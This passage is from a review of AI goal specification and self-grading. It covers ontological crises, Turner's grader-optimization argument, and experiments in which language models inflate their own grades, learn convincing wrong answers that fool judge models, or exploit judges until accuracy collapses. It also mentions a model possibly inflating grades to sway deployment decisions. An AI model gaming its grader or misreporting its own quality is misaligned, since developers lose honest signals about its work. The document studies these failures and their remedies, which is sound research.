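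Even when a variable matches something real, the AI can mistake the person's estimate of it for the thing itself. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI asks a person to rank possible worlds from pictures of them. The person ranks a world low if its news pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where no such picture appears. The AI concludes that the person objects to mass graves in the news, and it steers toward worlds where the killing stays hidden.

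Watching how people behave doesn't show whether they value something in the world or only evidence of it. Someone who wants a missing friend to be well will search for the friend, send money and welcome a letter, and so will someone who only wants evidence that the friend is well. In general, u can be replaced by its expected value given what the person sees and does, without changing the person's choices. The difference appears only when a helper has options that the person lacks. For example, a helper that learned to value the evidence could forge a letter from the friend.

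Language models have made part of this problem look easier. If someone asks a robot controlled by a good language model to pass the butter, it will usually find the butter they meant. Wentworth answers this sort of objection by arguing that an AI can understand what a person means without being trained to bring it about. Suppose developers train an AI to get a button pressed, and somebody promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what that person wants and still supply a design whose side effects become obvious only after the button is pressed.

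A person who lights incense for ghosts and then learns that ghosts don't exist might stop, or might carry on because the custom matters to their family. Knowing that there are no ghosts doesn't settle which they would choose, so an AI that decides what the incense was "really" for is revising the person's values for them.

### When the agent's model changes

An agent can have the same trouble with its own goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines an *ontology* as the model an agent uses to describe its environment. An *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent adopts a better ontology in which its old goal may no longer be well defined. Suppose an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not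 basic and have no sharp boundaries. Its new model may not contain atoms at all, so it has to work out what its goal now requires.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which keep the same form whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this approach because the agent may try to manipulate its reward signal. Goals of this kind led Ring and Orseau's agents to use the delusion box.

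The paper instead looks for a systematic way to translate the goal. Let O₀ be the old ontology and O₁ the new one. If U gives a value to every state in O₀, and a map φ turns each state of O₁ into a state of O₀ (or a set of probabilities over such states), then U and φ together give a value to every state in O₁. The problem is to choose φ, which should depend only on how the two models work and should match their states almost one to one if the models are nearly the same.

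The method in the paper searches for φ together with a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which may not be an exact inverse. For every action x, each model should be able to stand in for the other when predicting what x will do:

T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ and T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹,

where Tˣ is the table of probabilities for moving between states after action x. In words, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give about the same answer as predicting in the new model. Both models should also predict similar observations. The program adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and adjusts the maps to make the total small.

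The test case is a corridor. The agent believes that it has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. The best result from ten runs of the search gave this translation:

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Value under the goal |
|---|---|---|
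| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

So the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The result is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. Translating the middle cell into the old model and back gives the middle cell again only 27.6% of the time, because the old model has no middle cell.

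The calculation never uses U, which is useful for a system that judges its own goal. An agent that wanted to avoid the right end would get the same map as one that wanted to reach it. This independence would be easy to lose, because the search found several imperfect solutions, and an agent free to choose among them might prefer whichever it expected to give the most value. The paper's suggestion for practical use avoids this problem by having the programmer list the possible ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before turning the agent on. But the programmer would have to anticipate the right ontology. The method also works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones.

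Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI studies a broader version of the problem. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes *model splintering*, which happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. His example is the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. Physicists gave up the ether without having to throw out all their earlier physics, and Armstrong wants AI systems to carry their goals across such changes in a similarly sensible way.

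A concept can also splinter without any revolution in physics, when features that used to occur together come apart. Suppose that an agent learns the word "human" from ordinary examples. Nearly every human it meets has a living human body, a human mind and human parents, and nothing else has any of these. The agent could then score how human something is by

a × body + b × mind + c × parents,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. Every choice of weights gives an ordinary person a score of 1 and a chair a score of 0. The examples cannot tell the agent which weights to use, and it may have no reason to care until it meets something with a human mind and no body.

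### Searching for plans that a judge will like

If learned concepts are this fragile, a designer might prefer to give the agent a separate judge and tell it to find plans that the judge approves. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this makes things worse. In the designs he criticizes, an actor proposes plans, and a judge that he calls the *grader* scores them, perhaps by estimating how many diamonds each would produce. The actor's overriding aim is to find the plan with the highest score. Turner calls this *grader-optimization*, and his case against it runs as follows:

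1. The actor looks for plans that the grader rates highly.
2. Any grader of limited ability overrates some plans.
3. A strong enough search will find those plans.
4. The plans that the actor chooses will therefore be ones that fool the grader.

Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him want to work hard, or make him want to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard. At first he behaves much the same either way. But a boy who wants good evaluations may notice that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives better ratings to plans that keep her son near the gym. If he becomes much smarter than she is, he may discover that drawing certain meaningless symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at the right angle would score 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, because of a quirk in his model of her.

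The boy hasn't tampered with anything. The argument would still apply if the grader were a perfectly secure program, or an expert who exists only in the agent's model. A belief-based reward is also a grader in this sense if the agent aims to maximize it.

The errors do more damage when the actor searches more plans. Suppose the best legitimate plan scores 100, but one plan in a million is a trick that scores 1,000. An actor that draws five plans at random and picks the best will choose a trick about once in 200,000 decisions. If a plan has seven steps with ten options at each step, there are 10 million possible plans. An actor that checks them all will find about ten tricks and choose one every time. This is an extreme case of the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated.

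The second premise has exceptions. A grader that gives full marks to one exact sequence of actions and nothing to any other has no errors to exploit. Turner accepts this, but points out that to build such a grader, the designer must already know the right plan. The argument concerns graders that must recognize good plans their designers could not have written.

The third premise is more open to dispute, because a grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor cannot find its mistakes. Turner doubts that developers will manage this. His personal estimate was a chance of about 95% that they will fail to train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% if the grader is reasonably smarter. Experiments have measured how training exploits judges, but Turner's argument is about what a trained agent is trying to do, which training rewards alone do not determine.

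### An agent that wants diamonds

Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds rather than high estimates of diamonds. It would still evaluate its plans. Similarly, someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is evaluating plans, but they want a fun day. If they only wanted the highest possible fun rating, fooling their own sense of fun would work just as well.

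The agent in Turner's rough sketch starts with no plan and thinks of a handful of changes. It accepts a change if it expects that change to produce more diamonds, and repeats this until it can find no improvement. The agent can also predict that searching through millions of strange plans would probably turn up one that tricks it into getting fewer diamonds. This gives it a reason to avoid the kind of search that an agent that wants high scores has a reason to run.

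According to Turner, the agent's values also don't have to be perfect. One person might be obsessed with pink diamonds and another with white ones, and either would produce a lot of diamonds if they became vastly more capable. But an AI that wanted only high estimates of diamond production might make none. To instill the right value, Turner suggests taking a model that has already learned about the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds, though he acknowledges open questions.

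### Instilled values can also be wrong

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Turner had examined how one design fails but had not examined the other in the same way. If a supervisor mistakes the agent's pictures of diamonds for real diamonds during training and rewards it, the agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. Or the supervisor may reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, which at that stage leads it to make diamonds. Much later, with far more power, it fills the universe with clear quartz. The agent doesn't need to fool a grader in either case, because it is successfully pursuing its own values.

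Shah therefore thinks that a designer has to compare the risk that an agent seeking high evaluations will trick the evaluator with the risk that an agent with its own values will have the wrong ones. Turner had answered a similar worry by saying that values can survive damage, as when a person who no longer salivates at the word "candy" still loves candy. That is true, and losing part of a correct value may do little harm, but an agent whose value is attached to the wrong object will work just as hard for that object and can do a great deal of harm.

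Both researchers rely on thought experiments, so neither shows which error would be larger in practice. Turner does identify a real difference, which is that an agent seeking evaluations has a motive to find the grader's mistakes. He doesn't show that developers can instill a value accurately enough to get a better result than they would with a grader. Developers would also need somebody to recognize diamonds reliably during training, so they can't do without a judge altogether.

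Shah also objects to the claim that an agent with its own values will avoid misleading inputs. He imagines an agent that values diamonds and runs a huge number of diamond factories. It discovers a process that saves energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. At that scale, even a saving of 0.001% is worth having, so the agent studies its concept of a diamond to see if the impure stones qualify. It might conclude that they do. From the designer's point of view, it may have found a loophole in the word "diamond". The agent has no separate standard that would reveal the mistake, because it checks the stones against its own concept.

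Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, made the same point about the designer's role. The designer and the agent each want diamonds according to their own concept of a diamond. If those concepts differ, the agent sees a clever new way to make diamonds where the designer sees an exploit. The conflict disappears only if one leaves the designer out. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to unclear writing. He clarified that an agent can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer, and that his objection applies when the grade is the main or only thing the agent pursues.

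Human behavior suggests that having values of one's own does not fully protect an agent from being fooled. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that people who sincerely want the truth still talk themselves into strange ideologies, sometimes with nobody trying to deceive them. Turner accepts that such agents can be fooled, including by parts of themselves. In his example, a person's desire for luxury leads them to justify buying a golden laptop as altruistic, on the grounds that it would stimulate the economy and so help people.

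### Uploaded minds and embryos

Suppose an agent's job is to protect humans, and its score is the share of humans in its care who come to no harm. It looks after a hospital with 100 patients, 90 of whom stay safe. The hospital also has a server holding 900 uploaded minds, which are hypothetical programs that reproduce particular people's minds from detailed brain scans. The server runs without trouble, but a freezer in the fertility clinic fails and 25 embryos are lost.

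The agent's training examples included no uploads or embryos. On the formula for "human" above, an upload scores b, the weight on having a human mind. An embryo has human parents and arguably a living human body, so it scores c or a + c. Different weights can therefore include one and leave out the other, and the choice changes the agent's results:

| Who counts as human | Number covered | Number safe | Score |
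|---|---|---|---|
| Patients only | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Patients and uploads | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| Patients and embryos | 125 | 90 | 72% |
| Patients, uploads and embryos | 1,025 | 990 | 96.6% |

The agent scores highest if it counts uploads and leaves out embryos. Counting uploads raises its score by adding cases that were never in danger. Its verdict might also be right, but the score isn't evidence either way. Many thoughtful people would say that an exact copy of a person's mind deserves protection and that an early embryo is not yet a person, while others would say the reverse.

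None of the proposals so far removes the need to decide whether uploads count as human. A map between ontologies would depend on what the agent's models predict. A model that predicts conversations would place an upload close to a person, while one that predicts infections would not. If a grader is asked whether uploads are human, the agent will look for descriptions of uploads that get the answer it wants. An agent that values humans for their own sake isn't trying to earn a grade, but it still needs to know whether the programs on the server are among the humans it values. People can't just consult their own concept of a human either, because they formed it in a world without uploads.

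### Learning or rationalizing

Agents should sometimes redraw their categories. The agent in the corridor was right to accept a fifth cell, because its observations no longer fit four. In the hospital, the agent might learn that uploads remember their earlier lives and form new plans, or that the server holds only recordings of old conversations. Either discovery is a reason to revise its verdict, even for somebody with no stake in the score, but the fact that uploads would raise the score to 99% is not.

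A self-serving agent can also cite good reasons, as the buyer of the golden laptop did. A more useful test is to keep the evidence the same, reverse the agent's payoff and see if the verdict changes. Suppose the hospital agent were instead rewarded for the share of covered humans who came to harm. It would then maximize its payoff by defining humans as patients and embryos, 28% of whom were harmed. If the agent now classifies embryos as human and uploads as not human, after saying the opposite before, its payoff is determining its classification.

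The test also applies to agents that care directly about humans. A bodyguard and an assassin have opposite aims, but both need to identify the same person. Similarly, an agent that wanted to destroy diamonds should agree with one that wanted to make them about which stones are diamonds. The corridor method passes automatically because the goal plays no part in choosing the map. Asimov's robots are less likely to pass, because George Nine and George Ten might not have ranked themselves first if the best-qualified human had been required to obey everyone else.

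A verdict that stays the same when the payoff changes may still be wrong. An agent that mistakes quartz for diamond will do so whether it wants to make diamonds or destroy them. The test detects only errors caused by the payoff, so an agent can pass it with a bad concept learned from bad examples.

The test can also miss the influence of past rewards. If training has long rewarded an agent for leaving out difficult cases, the agent may keep leaving them out when somebody briefly reverses the reward. To catch this, developers would have to train two copies on the same evidence with opposite rewards and compare their verdicts, which would be expensive and could be dangerous if it meant rewarding an agent for harm. A capable agent might also recognize the test and give the same answer under both rewards, choosing whichever answer suits its real one. This is harder if developers ask separate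 copies that each know about only one reward.

The test can also raise false alarms, because a careful agent should *act* differently when the stakes change. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an upload is a person. It might refuse to delete the upload to save a few cents of electricity, but switch off the server if a patient's ventilator needs the power. Its estimate is 10% in both cases. So the test should compare the agent's estimates of what the thing is, taken before it weighs what to do.

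When the evidence cannot settle what belongs in a category, the designer can at least stop the agent from benefiting from its choice of definition. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that when people's values could reasonably extend in several ways, an AI should adopt a conservative mix of them. In the hospital example, one strict version of this rule would give the agent the lowest of its scores under the four definitions, which is 72%. The agent could not then raise its score by arguing for a more favorable definition, though it could still do so by getting a definition removed from the list. The rule would also push it to spend effort on embryos that some people do not regard as humans, possibly at the expense of patients whom everyone regards as human.

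The conservative choice also depends on the duty. A cautious agent would count doubtful cases as human under a rule against harming humans, but would exclude them under a rule about obeying humans, because otherwise it may end up taking orders from an upload or from itself. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes that the AI check with people at first and then continue alone once the questions go beyond what people can answer. From then on, the AI would again be deciding the scope of its own goal.

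## Training a model on grades it gives itself

The hospital agent is hypothetical, but developers already use language models to grade their own work during training. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and many tasks have no answer key. A model that could grade its own answers could train without human ratings or an answer key.

### From Constitutional AI to self-rewarding models

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then learns from the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers by those principles, and its choices replace human ratings in training a reward model. The model decides whether a particular answer complies with the principles, which people write.

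Weizhe Yuan and colleagues went further in 2024 with self-rewarding language models, in which one model writes answers, grades them, learns from the grades and repeats the process. Zhang, Yao and colleagues explain in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) that early methods of this kind often prompted the model to produce the grading criteria as well as the grades. This took so much computing that developers typically had the model grade saved answers between rounds of training instead of continuously.

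Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a loop that shows the basic procedure:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model, prompted as a judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one. A score of at least 0.5 is a pass.
3. For each question, the program pairs an answer that passed with one that failed.
4. Training makes the passing answer more likely relative to the failing one. The method is direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.
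5. The updated model writes the answers for the next round.

If all four answers to a question pass, or all four fail, there is no pair to learn from. If both answers in a pair are wrong, the model learns to write more like the one that passed.

This loop trains how the model answers but not how it grades. In a more direct setup, training reinforces the grade along with the rest of the output, so the model can increase its reward by giving itself a higher grade.

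### Grades as part of the output

Africa and Ting studied the direct setup, in which the model produces an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1 at each step. The implemented reward is g, while the intended reward is the true quality of y.

Their lemma makes two assumptions. One action earns the maximum reward of 1 and is available in every situation, and honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Let γ be the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that always takes the maximal action collects

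1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and no agent can collect more. An agent that does honest work once and then behaves as profitably as possible collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The first total equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), so the maximal action is better by at least 1 − r. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, for example, the totals are 10 and at most 9.8.

A model that grades itself can always give itself the top grade of 1 if nobody checks. Suppose an auditor checks a random share q of the grades and replaces every inflated one with 0. An inflated grade of 1 then earns 1 − q on average. If honest work earns r, inflating the grade is better only when q is below 1 − r. To remove the advantage, the auditor has to check one grade in five if honest work earns 0.8, and four in five if it earns 0.2.

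A model that gives itself the top grade earns 1 whether its answer is good or nonsense, so its reward no longer depends on the answer. The lemma doesn't imply that the model will do its job badly.

To see what happens in practice, Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have about 8 billion and 7 billion adjustable settings. The tasks were classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The three conditions differed in whether the model graded itself and whether the grade mattered:

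| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Grade minus accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score | No grade |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

On summarization, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

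The Honest and Selfgrade models graded themselves in response to the same prompts, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.92 comes from letting the grade set the reward. Part of that difference is due to the Selfgrade model writing worse summaries. If the Honest model's accuracy was also about 0.20, as its outside reward suggests, its average grade was about 0.75. Letting the grade set the reward would then have raised grades by about 0.20 and lowered accuracy by about 0.15.

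The 0.55 is harder to interpret. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. A model that graded such a summary 0.75 would look overconfident even if it judged the quality fairly. The Honest condition also didn't reward accurate grades. Whenever an answer scored well, training reinforced the grade along with it, even if the grade was much too high.

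On movie reviews, self-grading inflated grades by only about 0.20. In the Honest condition, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed top grade is more attractive on an ambiguous task, where honest work is less likely to earn a high reward. That fits the lemma, in which the gain from inflating a grade is 1 − r.

Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting propose that a capable enough model may treat task performance and grade inflation as two sources of reward. But correctness alone earned no reward in the Selfgrade condition, so Mistral may just have kept an ability that training didn't push it to lose. Once a model always gives itself the top grade, every reward equals the running average, so the training signal disappears whether its answers are good or bad.

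The experiments used small models on three simple tasks, and larger models might not inflate their grades or might do it less obviously. Africa and Ting also warn that taking the grade out of the reward may not be enough if a model understands how people use its grades, because it might inflate them to influence whether its developers deploy it.

### Learning to write convincing mistakes

When training reinforces only the answers, the model can't raise its reward just by writing a higher grade, so it has to produce answers that its judge will pass. Zhou tested whether this improves the answers, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A program compared each final answer with the official one, but the judge wasn't given the official answers and training didn't use them.

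The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge was already lenient at the start. Out of every 1,000 answers, it passed about 201 of the 209 correct ones and 515 of the 791 wrong ones. So about 72% of the answers that passed were wrong, and training used them all as examples to follow.

Zhou then checked whether the answers had become more convincing or the judge had become more lenient. With the original model as a fixed judge, 65% of the wrong answers written before training passed, compared with 89% of those written after, on a sample of 128 problems. The answers had therefore become more convincing to that judge. The new wrong answers were shorter on average and looked orderly, but their arithmetic was wrong. In a separate run, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the official ones, and the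 gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from the training algorithm.

The mistakes also fooled models that had played no part in the training. One run gave these results on the full test set:

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
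| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must agree | 44% | 55% |

The panel of three judges from different model families did only slightly better than Llama alone. If their errors had been independent, all three would have passed about 47% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). The 55% is also the lowest of three runs, which averaged 65%.

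Zhou argues that all such judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so making an answer more plausible gains votes from all of them. When the model was trained directly on the panel's verdict, the share of wrong answers that the whole panel passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share passed by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

This is the outcome that Turner predicted for a search against a grader, except that here the training algorithm did the searching.

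### How much room there is to exaggerate

Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and m the share of correct answers that it fails. The pass rate is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f. Subtracting a gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the percentage of answers that are wrong, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. If 80% of answers are wrong, the limit is 80 percentage points. The formula gives only the maximum, not how close training will come to it. In Zhou's main experiment, the limit was about 79 points and the overstatement after training reached 73.5.

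The same limit applies to Africa and Ting's results. A model that classifies 80% of movie reviews correctly cannot overgrade itself by more than 0.20, even if it gives every answer full marks. Small inflation on an easy task may therefore reflect good performance rather than honest grading.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and allowing only a final answer and a brief trace in a fixed format. When the models could reason at length, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model started at 89%, the judge slightly understated its accuracy. The headline result therefore describes a model whose answers are mostly wrong, rather than how this model normally does grade-school math. A model can also get most answers wrong on real tasks without these restrictions.

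Computer programming was such a task for Qwen3-1.7B. Even when it could reason freely, only about 30% of its programs passed hidden tests, and before any training, it overstated that share by 27.5 points when judging the programs. Using the judge to choose among several attempts widened the gap. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true one by 20 points with one program per problem and by 59 points when the judge picked one of 16, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

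The restricted format also limited how much the model could learn from any reward. Even training on the official answers raised accuracy by only about three points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that self-judging can reward convincing mistakes, but weak evidence about whether it can also teach a model to solve problems.

### Making the judge answer first

When told to work out the answer itself before scoring, the judge still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and passed a candidate answer only if the two matched, the rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate answer in both cases.

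Zhou calls this *de-anchoring*, because an answer that the judge has already seen can anchor its judgment. In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate answer at all. On the full test set, the judge in this version passed about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

If the judge really reaches its answer independently, it can pass a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. That can't happen more often than the judge is wrong, so

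f ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on problems where the candidate is wrong.

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems as a judge, which puts the limit at about 7%. The 71.9% under the earlier prompt is far above that limit, which suggests that the judge was not really solving the problems independently, despite being instructed to.

When Zhou also used the stricter version as the training reward, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. In a replication with Gemma-3-12B as the writer, ordinary self-judging inflated the pass rate in three of five runs, while de-anchored judging by Qwen3-4B prevented inflation in all three runs that used it. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the remedy corrected the score but did not improve the model.

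It worked so well partly because the judge was a much better solver than the writer. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a writer with restricted reasoning, so the judge's own answers could serve as an answer key. Without that advantage, a model that fails at a problem as a writer will often fail at it as a judge too. On the programming problems, making the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

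The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, such as numbers. Two good summaries of the same article, by contrast, will almost never be identical. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a grading rubric or a set of tests instead, and leaves this for future work.

### Asking the model whether it is right

A model can learn from its own grades when it is able to improve. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, but let it write out full solutions. The model then read each solution and answered a *meta-question*, one that applies to every problem in a dataset, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the reply "Yes". For each problem, training compared six solutions and reinforced those that scored above their average.

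Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% without an answer key, and training with the official answers produced almost the same curve. Starting accuracy was low here, as in Zhou's experiment, but this model could learn to do much better, and the solutions it rated highly were correct often enough for the training to work.

Then Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had leveled off. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy fell sharply. The model began filling its solutions with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeating the final answer over and over. The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever the question suggests.

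Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. During the initial improvement, it made little difference whether the judge was the current model or a fixed copy from before training. Accuracy also fell after an early peak when the judge was SmolLM3 or Gemma 3, two unrelated models that stayed fixed. A model can therefore learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses even when the judge is a separate model.

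Rentschler and Roberts found that showing the judge the correct answers to a small fraction of the problems helped much more. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when the judge had answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers for 1%.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help, though they did not test this. Suppose a judge that is given the answer assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a correct solution and 0.001 for a wrong one. The rewards for the two solutions differ by about 6.9. If the judge isn't given the answer, a wrong solution with convincing phrases might get 0.99 and a plainer one 0.90, a difference of about 0.1. One problem with a known answer can then outweigh dozens of problems without one. Each update used 96 problems, so when 1% of problems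 had known answers, each update included about one of them.

Developers could also stop training before the collapse, but to know when, they would need to measure real accuracy, which also requires some ground truth.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Test-time reinforcement learning grades answers by vote instead of asking for a verdict. The model answers the same question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. All the votes come from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could match the most common answer every time by answering "0" to every math problem.

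They also prove that the most common answer takes over. Let π be its probability on one question. The proof assumes that it wins every vote, so it always earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. A small training step of size η then raises ln π by about

η × π × ‖∇ ln π‖²,

where ‖∇ ln π‖ measures how strongly ln π responds to changes in the model's settings. This quantity is never negative. In the simplified model that the proof uses, with a separate adjustable score for each answer, it reaches zero only when π is 1, so π keeps rising toward 1. The correct answer appears nowhere in the calculation. A wrong answer that starts out as the most common therefore takes over in the same way as a right one.

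In reality the most common answer can lose a vote by chance. *Co-RL* (2026) contains a proof that allows for this when a question has two possible answers. Let p be the probability of the correct answer, and suppose that the model answers three times. If all three answers agree, they earn the same reward and there is nothing to learn. If two are correct, training favors the correct answer, and if only one is correct, training favors the wrong one. The chance of the first outcome minus the chance of the second is

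3p²(1 − p) − 3p(1 − p)² = 3p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.4, the vote favors the wrong answer 43.2% of the time and the correct one 28.8%. On average p therefore falls, which makes the correct answer even less likely to win later votes. The proof covers any odd number of answers.

When two answers are almost equally common, luck in the first few votes can decide between them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, simulated a question with ten options and two close leaders, and the runner-up took over in 30% of runs. For a model with a separate score for each answer, they show that when training steps are small, the runner-up's chance is approximately

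P(σY > Δ/√η),

where Y is a standard normal random variable, Δ is the leader's initial advantage in score, η is the step size and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. Smaller steps average out more of the noise, so the initial leader wins more reliably. This makes training more predictable, but it helps accuracy only if the leader is right.

In a real network the answers share settings, so lowering the probability of an unpopular answer can also change the relative probabilities of the leading ones. Hwang and colleagues accounted for this when they predicted, before training, which answer would win on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. Among the questions they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 were decided, and none later switched to another answer.

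Developers can try to keep a model producing rarer answers by rewarding variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove for a simplified model that a method that treats all answers alike preserves their ranking from most to least common. It can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it cannot make that answer overtake a more common wrong one. In their test on math problems, a bonus for rare answers raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct but lowered the chance that a single attempt was correct.

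Those two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the model is right 80% of the time on 70 of them and 30% of the time on the other 30. Its average accuracy is 65%. If majority training makes the model always give its more common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%. But the model now gets the 30 harder questions wrong however many times it tries, whereas before training, 32 attempts at each question would almost certainly have included a correct answer to every one.

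### Where self-training still helps

The example also shows why training on majority votes often works. When the most common answer is usually right, training on it makes the model more consistent and raises its average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school math problems. Accuracy was 63.6% before training, 67.8% after training on majority votes, and 67.4% after training with a standard method that used the correct answers.

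At each step of a solution, the paper's own method measures which of the sampled final answers the model gives the highest probability. It gives more reward to solutions whose own answer becomes the most likely early and stays that way. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the solution's own answer was the most likely at 82% of the steps in correct solutions and 24% in incorrect ones. This is useful information that a count of final answers leaves out. But the signal still comes from the model's own probabilities, so a solution that commits to a wrong answer in the first line can also earn a high reward. On MATH-500 the method reached 68.2%, barely more than majority voting.

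A model that grades itself can also check its reasoning, which an answer key doesn't do. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on problems with the correct answer attached, then tested it with a random answer attached instead. After training with an answer key, the model often made up reasons for the random answer, because the key had rewarded copying the attached answer as much as solving the problem. Training the model on its own answers to "Is the answer correct?" had the same result. When the question was whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, the model mostly ignored the random answer and got over 80% of the problems right.

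They also combined a reward from an answer key with one from a meta-question about whether a passage supported the model's answer. On FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it has learned, accuracy was 28.2% before training, 61.8% with the key alone and 70.4% with both rewards. On the eight reading tests that supplied the training questions, average accuracy was lower with both rewards (57.0%) than with the key alone (62.1%). About two thirds of that difference came from one test, DROP, where accuracy was 24.2% with both rewards and 50.7% with the key alone.

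## Language model judges that favor their own work

A reward can teach a language model to overrate its own answers, but some models seem to do so without being rewarded for it. Researchers call this tendency *self-preference*. It matters when a model ranks a group of models that includes itself, reviews its own code, or chooses between its own draft and someone else's.

A strong model should prefer its own answers to a weak model's, so a high score for its own work doesn't prove favoritism. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a case where the raw scores are misleading. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, two models of similar size, answered the same 500 requests, and each then judged whose answers were better. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time, which suggests that Qwen favored itself. But a panel of three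 other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own work.

### Comparing the judge with a reference

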